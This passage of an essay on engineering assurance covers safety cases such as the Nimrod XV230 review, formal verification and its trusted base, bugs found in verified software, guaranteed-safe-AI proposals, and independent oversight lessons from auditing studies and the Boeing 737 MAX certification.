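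The authors have to revise the case whenever the machine or its use changes. The Council also suggests that reviewing a case should cost no more than a tenth of what it cost to write, since a case is of little use if only its authors can follow it.

### Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel most likely overflowed from a tank during in-flight refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. According to Risktec's summary, *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, the review also found that design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part.

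BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before the RAF lost Nimrod XV230, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Haddon-Cave Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave nevertheless called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that, with proper care, the work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, a finding reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The same summary records that BAE left hazards marked "Open" and "Unclassified" without telling its customer. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that one man whose job included giving independent assurance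 signed off BAE's reports, or approved the signing, without reading them.

Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This argument from operating record was a poor one. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, so the aircraft had flown in its final form for only about twelve years when work on the safety case began. The assumption also made the analysis seem pointless, and people who are already sure that an aircraft is safe will treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

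The inquiry's members knew in hindsight where the fire had started. Even so, hazard analysis is meant to find hazards like a pipe hot enough to ignite fuel. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, condemned such "paper safety" and again proposed calling safety cases "Risk Cases", so that the conclusion would no longer be in the title. The British military's manual, the MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, now lists pitfalls from the Nimrod case.

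### Arguing against yourself

Leveson thinks the problem extends beyond one bad piece of work. She argues that if a company asks its engineers to show that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

This objection is serious, but it also applies to engineers who never write a safety case. They can fool themselves just as easily, and they leave no argument for a critic to challenge. The more important question is whether safety cases prevent accidents, which is hard to answer. Habli and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (2020) reviews existing work on what evidence could settle it and describes how researchers might make progress.

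Many defenders accept Leveson's diagnosis and build the search for faults into the case. They write down "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. For the radiation machine, one defeater might be that the testers used new interlocks, while hospitals will use theirs for ten years. Another might be that a technician disables the interlock during a repair and forgets to restore it. Defenders must refute each defeater with evidence or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They also keep the refuted ones on file so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see the answer.

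Bloomfield and Rushby agree that the main dangers are complacency and confirmation bias. Their method, Assurance 2.0, allows only five kinds of step in an argument, and the lower claims should normally guarantee the one above. An engineer can't conclude that a system is safe because every part is safe without adding the claim that the parts do not endanger one another. The method also requires the engineer to ask how much a piece of evidence raises the probability of a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. By this test, thirty years of flying would have been weak evidence of safety, because an aircraft with a rare fire hazard could easily have had the same record.

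These rules would have made the weaknesses of the Nimrod's safety case harder to overlook, but they could not have made anyone care about them. BAE's analysts did record that some hazards were open. A tired engineer can also mark a defeater "refuted" without checking it properly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore also want people with different views to write counter-cases, which argue that the system is not safe. Their recommendations rest on long experience, and they don't compare accident rates with and without the method.

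Some safety arguments are open to very few defeaters. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb, because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this argument much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is improbable. It rests on a physical reason why the explosion can't happen, so it doesn't depend on a correct estimate of a rare event's probability.

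### Performance or understanding

Self-driving car developers disagree about whether they need to know why a car behaves as it does before they trust it. Between 2019 and 2021, social scientists on the "Driverless Futures?" project interviewed 50 developers, researchers and policymakers in Britain, the United States and Europe. Some drew their confidence mainly from performance. They reasoned that human drivers kill a known number of people, so cars that crash less often are safer, and how they do it doesn't much matter. Others, often people who had worked on the safety of other complex systems, wanted an explanation of the car's behavior first.

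The second group criticised the numbers. One interviewee from a large car company said that driving a hundred miles along a simple, straight road shows nothing significant. A safety engineer doubted that anyone could know whether a risk figure was right without understanding the design behind it. The same engineer wanted a safety case to start from the assumption that the car will kill somebody and then look for everything wrong with it, which is very close to what Leveson recommends. Another engineer said that someone at the company must take personal responsibility for the system, and that nobody could do so for a neural network whose decisions they couldn't explain.

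A specialist at a start-up replied that people accept vaccines because of statistics, without understanding how they work. This is a fair point, and it has become stronger since the interviews because Waymo can now cite hundreds of millions of miles instead of a promise. But a vaccine trial tests the same product that patients later receive, whereas Waymo's record came from ordinary streets and did not apply to closed freeway lanes. An engineer who understood how the software recognises a closed lane might have predicted the problem, although she could also have been wrong, as Boeing's designers were about aluminium.

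## Formal verification: what a proof of correctness proves

Engineers can know a program more exactly than they can know a sheet of aluminium, because a program is written in a language with precise rules. In formal verification, they use those rules to prove mathematically that a program, or a model of one, meets its specification. A computer usually checks the proof. The proof can cover every possible input, including rare ones that no tester would try. How much it contributes to safety depends on what the engineers assumed.

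### Two valves

Suppose a factory tank has two valves, A for acid and B for bleach. The liquids give off chlorine gas when they mix, so the valves must never be open together. A small program controls them. It keeps two numbers in memory, *a* and *b*, each of which is 1 when the program has opened that valve and 0 when it has closed it. Both start at 0, and the program accepts four commands:

- Open A: if *b* is 0, set *a* to 1. Otherwise do nothing.
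- Open B: if *a* is 0, set *b* to 1. Otherwise do nothing.
- Close A: set *a* to 0.
- Close B: set *b* to 0.

The specification is that *a* and *b* are never both 1. An operator can send the commands in any order, and there are about 10³⁰ sequences of just 50 commands, so nobody could test them all.

A proof needs only five short checks. The specification holds at the start, when both numbers are 0. Now suppose it holds when a command arrives. The two "close" commands can't break it, because they never turn a 0 into a 1. "Open A" sets *a* to 1 only when *b* is 0 and leaves *b* unchanged, so the two numbers can't both be 1 afterwards. The same reasoning applies to "open B". Every command therefore preserves the specification, so it holds after any number of commands in any order.

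McCarthy (1989), in *The very idea of program verification*, traces this method to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each used it to prove a small program correct. Proofs about real programs can run to millions of lines, so engineers write them in a formal language and have a computer check every step.

### The trusted base

The proof about the valves is sound, but the factory could still fill with chlorine.

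The specification may leave out a hazard. If both valves feed the same pipe, some acid stays in the pipe after valve A closes and mixes with the bleach when valve B opens. The program still meets its specification, because the valves are never open together. Proof is a form of verification, so someone still has to validate the specification.

The engineers' model of the hardware may also be wrong. The number *a* records what the program ordered, so a valve rusted open will keep leaking acid while *a* is 0. The proof assumes that the computer finishes one command before it starts the next. On a computer with two processors, one might handle "open A" while the other handles "open B". Each could check the other valve's number, find 0, and open its own valve.

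A compiler, the program that translates readable code into machine instructions, could wrongly drop the check on *b*. The proof checker is also software and might accept an invalid proof.

A proof's trusted base is everything the proof relies on without proving. Here it includes the specification, the models of the valves and the processor, the compiler and the proof checker. Engineers can shrink the trusted base, for example by also proving the compiler correct, but they can't eliminate it, because a proof about valves has to start from some description of a valve.

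### Does anyone need to read the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that proofs would never give people confidence in real software. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians have read its proof, restated it and used the result.
2. Nobody will do this for a proof about a program, because it is long and dull and has no use outside that program.
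3. So proofs about programs can't earn the trust that mathematical proofs do.

De Millo and colleagues had good evidence that mathematicians can miss a flaw in a proof. Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese team had announced contradictory results in topology. The teams exchanged proofs, but neither could find a flaw in the other's until a third team's work supported the Americans. To illustrate that program proofs can be too long for people to check, De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof.

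The standard reply is that a computer can check those 20,000 lines, however tedious they are. De Millo and colleagues thought fully automatic verification was impossible, and predicted that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real program. Engineers have since produced machine-checked proofs for a compiler, an operating system kernel and several encryption libraries, although the proofs still need much human guidance. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, recalls that when an editor chose De Millo and colleagues' paper for a collection of classics, a colleague objected that it overreached.

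De Millo and colleagues also said that trusting an automatic verifier would be blind faith. This is too strong, because many people use the same proof checkers for unrelated proofs, so an error in a checker has many chances to be noticed. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, accept that proving is a social activity but see no conflict with formal verification.

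Several of the 1979 objections still hold. People's needs are informal and a program is formal, so somebody has to use judgement to translate one into the other. A proof checker cannot determine whether the specification "never both open" is what the factory needs. People therefore still need the social process that De Millo and colleagues valued, but they should apply it to the specification.

They also pointed out that a match between a program and its specification is weaker evidence if engineers kept adjusting each to fit the other, and they worried that proof would make designers careless. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because "Runtime software errors should not occur in verified programs." AECL made a similar mistake when it left hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.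 However good the proof is, the factory should keep a mechanical device that stops both valves from opening at the same time.

### Can a proof reach the machine?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer made a more basic objection in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure. But a running program causes physical events, which people can learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. He concluded that using proof to guarantee a program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility".

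Many computer scientists were furious. One letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, complained that Fetzer had misrepresented verification as an attempt to provide an absolute guarantee. But some supporters of verification had made strong claims. Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, had written that deduction from a program's text could in principle reveal all the consequences of running it "in any given environment". The last four words matter because the environment includes most of the trusted base.

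In *Fetzer*, the engineer Peter Ladkin (2019) offers a very short refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if every program meets that specification, the proof is trivial, so it is possible to verify a real program. He is right, but his example also shows that a proof can be worthless if the specification requires nothing of the program.

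The logician Barwise gave a fuller answer to Fetzer's objection in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). Mathematicians prove theorems about a model of a computer, just as they do about a model of the solar system, and the conclusions apply to the real thing as far as the model fits it. Fetzer's objection would therefore count equally against all applied mathematics. Barwise thought computers were, if anything, easier to model than most physical things, because people built them and understand them well.

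Barwise was much less confident about modelling the world around the computer. Many faults arise because the designers didn't foresee a situation or how people would use the system. He wrote that modelling a computer or the solar system is easy compared with modelling an air traffic control system, since a good model of that might have to include what its users believe and want, and how well they can handle a mouse.

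Fetzer was right that no proof guarantees what a physical machine will do, but he was wrong to conclude from this that proofs achieve little. A proof shows what follows if its assumptions are true, so engineers can concentrate their tests on those assumptions.

### Where verified software has failed

If this is right, faults in verified software should mostly lie in the trusted base and in code that nobody proved correct. We can check this against two studies.

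Compilers are easy to compare, because two correct compilers should turn the same program into machine code that gives the same answer. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and investigated when the results differed. They found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017).

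The C compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the original program. Yang and colleagues traced CompCert's bugs mainly to the part that first reads the C program, which the proof did not then cover. They also found that its model of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Other compilers often made mistakes while optimising code, but the team found none in CompCert's proved optimising stages after about six years of computer time spent testing.

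Fonseca and colleagues studied distributed systems, in which several computers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when messages are lost or a machine fails. The rules for doing this, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers read the code of three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and tested them with duplicated messages, failed disk operations and other faults. In more than eight months of looking, they found no protocol bugs, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

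Eleven of the 16 bugs affected the shim layer, the code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer could lose data if a server crashed after erasing the old copy but before safely writing the new one. Chapar's depended on reliable message delivery but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them.

One of these 11 bugs is harder to classify. Verdi crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, because a function generated from proved code ran out of memory. The proof covered the function's answers but not its memory use, so the proof was correct even though the server crashed.

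Two bugs were in specifications. One check in an example program for Chapar could never fail, a real case of the worthless specification in Ladkin's argument. The other bug, in IronFleet's specification, is still disputed. IronFleet's program carried out each request only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers changed seven lines so that the program could repeat a request, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed the gap but said they had known about it and did not consider it a bug.

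The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of them acted together. The prover in IronFleet's package, the program that searches for proofs, crashed at once because its supporting files were for a different kind of computer. Another tool treated the crash as a success, so it would approve any program, even one containing a plainly false statement. None of the three bugs was in the core software that reasons about proofs.

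These systems were research prototypes, and a search can't show that no other bugs exist. Still, the proved parts did so well for a good reason, which is that a proved property fails only if the developers make one mistake in the program and another in the specification or the tools that hides it. For comparison, the researchers sampled 555 bugs from a year of reports for four widely used systems without proofs. Twelve were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warned against comparing the totals, because these systems have many more features and users.

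### Kobeissi and Cryspen

A dispute in 2026 was about how developers describe verified software to the public. The company Cryspen, which Nadim Kobeissi calls CE Labs in his publications, makes an encryption library called libcrux. According to *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a post from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, Cryspen said that the library "has been formally verified" and offered "the highest level of assurance".

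*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code. One of these made the library give different results on different types of processor and caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in specifications and proofs.

Cryspen replied in February 2026, a week after the first findings appeared and before Kobeissi had published all thirteen. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) wrote for the company that not all of libcrux was verified, that the library was still in pre-release, and that users also had to trust the compiler and the proof tools. He admitted introducing one of the bugs, in code that didn't run on the machines he had tested. But he said nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. He also reported that the developers of HACL*,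 an older verified library, had found errors in its specifications twice in nine years.

Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, then looked for bugs in the verified part and published the results in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*. Two of the bugs were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard method, meant to resist quantum computers, for agreeing on a secret key. In one, a formula had to round the result of a division to the nearest whole number, which means adding half the divisor before dividing. The specification added 1,664, which was right for the formula above it but wrong for this one, so an input of 0 gave 832 instead of 0. The third bug was in a proof, which falsely stated that certain numbers between 0 and 4,095 could never exceed 1.

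Kobeissi himself says that the running code did both ML-KEM calculations correctly and only the specifications were wrong. Nobody could have completed a valid proof that correct code matched an incorrect specification, so a real attempt would have exposed the mistakes. But the build settings made the proof tool accept the relevant modules without checking them, even though Cryspen's documentation listed them as verified.

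These three bugs therefore don't contradict Bhargavan if "verified code" means running code whose proof a tool had checked, but Kobeissi has a strong case if it means whatever Cryspen's documentation listed as verified. The fourth specification bug, in a digital signature method called ML-DSA, is a more ordinary failure of the trusted base, in which a wrong description of multiplication undermined proofs that relied on it.

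The two sides also disagree about what counts as part of the library. The processor-dependent bug was in a supporting layer outside the proofs. Symbolic Software (2026) replied that this makes no difference to people whose encryption failed. Both points are right. The bug is good evidence against telling users that the whole library is verified, but no evidence against the method of proof. Bhargavan wrote that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

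Cryspen's translation tool converts ordinary code into a form that the proof software can handle. Kobeissi argues in *Verification Facade* (2026) that this translation can lose details that matter for security. A proof about the translated version might then be valid but not apply to the program people run.

Trying to prove a program correct can reveal faults that testers would miss. Apple verified its own versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026). This revealed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could in rare cases produce wrong output. Apple fixed it before release and still recommends combining proof with conventional testing.

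### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar approach for AI systems that act in the world. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

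Suppose an AI runs the whole factory instead of two valves. The world model would have to cover the pipes, the chemistry and the workers. The specification might require the chance of a gas leak to stay below one in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that a plan met this limit before the AI carried it out.

The obvious objection is that the safety guarantee depends mostly on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out a pipe, gas can still leak even though the proof is valid. Barwise's point about users applies here too, because the model has to predict what a tired worker does when an alarm sounds. Modeling an AI that gives advice to millions of people would be even harder.

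Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model doesn't have to be complete. It can include its own uncertainty and use cautious assumptions, and the proof can then put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In the factory, for example, engineers who don't know how quickly a valve closes could allow for any time up to ten seconds. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to inspect the model.

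The proposal works well for quantities engineers know they are unsure about. It doesn't help with a pipe that nobody thought to include, and hazard analysis has the same problem. A very cautious model may also make it impossible to prove that any useful action is safe. The proposal therefore looks most promising for narrow tasks in places engineers already understand well.

Work in 2026 has mostly made the proofs faster to produce. Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the proposal, is involved through his Beneficial AI Foundation in a project with Signal to verify its encryption software. In a talk on this and related work, Lean FRO (2026), which develops the proof language Lean, described an AI-assisted proof about part of another programming language. The proof took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five or six months without AI.

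*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports that an AI system could verify widely used encryption code within hours. But people first had to supply the specifications and a library of trusted facts, and one of the proofs didn't cover the versions of the code that use special processor instructions. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) explains that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because Lean checks every proof independently.

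In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced a much larger proof about Signal's encryption library. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote more than six million lines of Lean. The proof covers the machine instructions themselves, so instead of trusting the compiler, people have to trust the team's descriptions of the processor and of how Linux runs a program.

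The work took four weeks, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat (2026), and human experts reviewed every specification. The team put two old bugs back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions unsafe. This check is useful because a specification with no requirements would not have exposed the bugs.

The DeepMind researchers said most of their effort went into specifications, and "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove". Their experience supports the objection to guaranteed safe AI, since encryption has published standards to start from and there are none for a factory full of people. Tom's Hardware adds that the proof probably wouldn't catch malicious code elsewhere in the app that copied people's messages.

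A proof can rule out whole classes of error in a program. The remaining doubt is then about the specification and the rest of the trusted base, which helps when those are easier to examine than the program. The specification for the two valves is a single sentence. A chemist who had never read code could understand it and might ask what happens to the acid left in the pipe.

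## Independent oversight: what it adds and how it fails

The chemist is useful partly because she didn't design the valves. She knows things the programmers don't, she gains nothing by calling the tank safe, and the programmers can't fire her. People who call a checker independent may mean any of these three things:

- Different methods and assumptions: the checker reasons from a different starting point, so she is less likely to repeat the designers' mistakes.
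- No stake in the answer: she is no better off if she approves the design than if she rejects it.
- No subordination: the designers and their managers can't dismiss her, cut her pay or overrule her.

A checker can be independent in one way but not in others. A retired engineer who spent thirty years at the pump company may have no stake in the pump and no boss, but she will probably make the company's usual assumption about syringes. An engineer from a rival firm may think differently, but he gains if the pump fails its review. A pharmacist whom the company hires to check the pump knows things its engineers don't, but she may want more work from the company.

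Car makers define independence mostly by the reviewer's place in the organisation. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, has levels that require the reviewer to be a different person from the author, or to come from a different team or department. In *Independence and Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that this is not enough for self-driving cars. He imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the car launches on time and will fire anyone who refuses to sign off. Moving the assessor to another department doesn't help much if her stock options become worthless when the launch is late.

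Koopman calls a review independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular answer. Competence belongs in the definition because a company that wants approval can choose reviewers who won't notice the problems. He also thinks that consultants who helped a company prepare for an assessment shouldn't carry it out, since they would be assessing their own work.

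### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a design has 100 flaws and each of two reviewers misses 20 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, both reviewers miss only 4 of the flaws (0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent). If they share all their assumptions, they miss the same 20 flaws, and the second review finds nothing that the first missed.

Most pairs of reviewers probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10 of the 100 flaws are invisible to anyone with the reviewers' training, and each reviewer independently misses 10 of the other 90. Both will then miss about 11 flaws, the 10 invisible ones and one other. Adding a third reviewer with the same training and skill would reduce that only to about 10.

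Now suppose the company asks a nurse instead. She misses half of all flaws, but which ones she misses has nothing to do with the engineers' training, so she would find about half of the 11 that remain. Although she is a much worse reviewer than either engineer, she would find about five times as many of the remaining flaws as a third engineer would. These figures are invented, and real errors are seldom unrelated, as Knight and Leveson found with their 27 programmers. Still, a buyer who hears that two experts approved a design should ask whether they trained in the same place.

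### Who pays the auditor

Reviewers also need to report what they find. In Gujarat, India, many industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit, but the true share was 59 per cent.

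The researchers then ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants and put about half, chosen at random, under a new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Skill alone does not explain the difference, because auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one. The plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much emissions vary between plants. They presumably did so because a favourable report had become harder to buy.

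This is strong evidence that a stake in the answer corrupts checking, and that changing the incentives can improve it. Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so the main result doesn't show how much each one contributed. The result also depends on someone being able to climb the chimney again and repeat the measurement, which nobody can do for a claim that a new aircraft will fail once in a billion hours. The experiment therefore supports making reviewers' pay independent of what they conclude about a design, but it can't show that honest reviewers would find the flaws.

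### Random inspections

Brief inspections by outsiders can also improve safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Inspectors usually go where accidents have happened, so without random selection the inspected workplaces would look more dangerous. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs for injured workers. The researchers found no harm to sales, credit ratings, jobs or wages.

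The same team later studied a federal programme that targeted inspections at workplaces with high injury rates, two to four times the national rate according to Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the work. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 per cent.

Inspectors already understand the danger of a saw without a guard, and workshop injuries are common enough to count. A new design may have hazards that aren't on any inspector's list. But inspectors made factories safer without knowing them as well as the managers did, which is some evidence against the argument that outsiders can't judge complex technology.

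### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known recent test of that argument. Boeing designed it to compete with a new Airbus and gave it larger engines, which made it less stable in certain conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure its angle to the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one.

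Boeing expected pilots to correct any MCAS malfunction, although most didn't know the system existed. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond to such a problem within four seconds. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

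In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX with a faulty sensor nearly crashed on its way to Jakarta. A third pilot riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain didn't mention this remedy in the maintenance log. The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft and counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, again after a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, and 157 people died.

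The airlines may have made mistakes too. For example, investigators rejected photographs that a Lion Air mechanic had offered as proof of his repair, because they showed a different aircraft. But designers have to expect sensors to fail and mechanics to make mistakes, so they should consider what happens if a sensor is wrong at the start of a hazard analysis.

#### What the regulator knew

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under its delegation programme, some Boeing employees acted as the agency's "authorised representatives" and checked whether the design met the rules. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had handed 87 per cent of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. Dowling (2021) reports in *FAA again under fire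 over MAX certification process* that the FAA office that supervised Boeing had 47 employees.

At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also found that four of these representatives knew about the ten-second simulator test, and found no evidence that any of them had told the FAA. In 2015 one representative asked inside Boeing whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with the single sensor.

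In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Hours later the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed didn't learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing did not send the agency certification documents on the changes.

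Boeing had a reason to avoid attention. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could fly the MAX without costly simulator training, and had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if they turned out to need it. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who replied said they felt "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

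#### Findings and reforms

The House committee blamed Boeing's assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote its report, but a Senate inquiry under a Republican chairman was also harsh. The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA hadn't fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that the representatives weren't independent enough under Boeing's delegation arrangements.

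Yet the same auditors concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The House committee took the crash of a compliant aircraft as proof that the system needed to be fixed. This seems right, and it means an approval can follow the correct procedure and still be poor evidence of safety.

The FAA grounded the MAX for about twenty months. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors and doesn't keep pushing the nose down, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. The Senate Commerce Committee found that even then, Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. The original assumption about pilots' reaction time was one of those that had proved wrong.

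In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Among other things, it requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, gives the agency more control over the people who act for it inside companies, and penalises managers who interfere with them. The inspector general made 14 recommendations in 2021 and lists two as still open. One of those two is to update the rule for adding new technology to an old aircraft model, as Boeing did when it added MCAS to the 737.

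The FAA also took back responsibility for inspecting each finished MAX and issuing its airworthiness certificate, and later did the same for the 787. These inspections can't catch everything. The MAX that lost a door panel in January 2024 was only about two months old, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's (2024) audit of the FAA's production oversight. According to AVweb's *FAA Lets Boeing Certify 737 MAX, 787 Again*, the FAA let Boeing resume some of this work from 29 September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Boeing also kept its wider authority to do certification work for the FAA, which the agency had renewed for three years from June 2025. The FAA therefore still delegates certification work to Boeing, but supervises it more closely.

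### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

It survived partly because nobody has found a good substitute. Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, argues that regulators of complex technology have to delegate, and that more money wouldn't change this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Rules and tests don't settle whether an aircraft is safe, because somebody has to judge what they mean and whether they fit the case.
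2. Only people who work closely with the technology can make those judgements well.
3. Regulators don't work closely enough with it.
4. So regulators must rely on the manufacturer's engineers, and what they can assess for themselves is whether those engineers are competent and honest.

Downer uses "second-order" regulation to mean judging the people who build a technology rather than the technology itself. One British defence regulator said there were parts of an organisation that he "wouldn't trust to program a fruit machine" and others that were fine for safety-critical work. Regulators learn whom to trust by dealing with engineers for years and hearing what they think of one another. Downer compares this to how most people accept the age of the Earth by trusting geologists, without dating rocks themselves.

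Good evidence supports the third premise. An internal FAA review in 1989 found that its staff had delegated practically all the work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system because they didn't know the system well enough to set the tests. By 1992 the agency had about 11 designated engineers in industry for each of its own certification staff, up from 3 in 1980. A year later, congressional auditors estimated that manufacturers' engineers did 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work.

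That last figure is higher than the 87 per cent for the MAX, although the two counts may not measure the same thing. American airline travel became much safer in between, with deaths per passenger falling by 95 per cent in the twenty years before 2018, according to FAA figures cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Heavy delegation can evidently coexist with a very good safety record, so the percentage alone can't explain the MAX crashes. The choice of tasks to delegate matters more, and assessing a novel system that can move the tail without the pilot's command is a poor one to delegate.

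The second premise is weaker. FAA officials didn't need years of hands-on experience to see the problem with MCAS, because an outsider with an ordinary engineering degree could understand that the system relied on one sensor and that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to react. The FAA lacked this information, which people at Boeing had in writing. Specialist knowledge would have helped officials decide what to ask for, but even without it they could have asked for every simulator test in which a pilot had reported a catastrophic result.

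The FAA also had reason to doubt the people it was relying on. By 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing. It found, among other things, that employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented the company instead. Boeing paid $12 million and promised to improve. So even if Downer is right that regulators mostly judge people, the FAA let these people handle MCAS despite the evidence it had about them.

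Oversight is therefore useful even when the designers know far more than the regulator. An outsider can compare a company's claims with the company's own records, ask for evidence, and refuse to approve the product until the company provides it. Like the designers, she may still miss a flaw that nobody has thought of, as inspectors missed the weakness in the Aloha Airlines fuselage.

### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

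The FDA's refusal to approve thalidomide shows how much an outside reviewer can achieve without knowing what is wrong with a product. In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA to sell the drug, a sedative already on sale in West Germany, Britain and many other countries. The file went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier, and her superiors expected an easy case.

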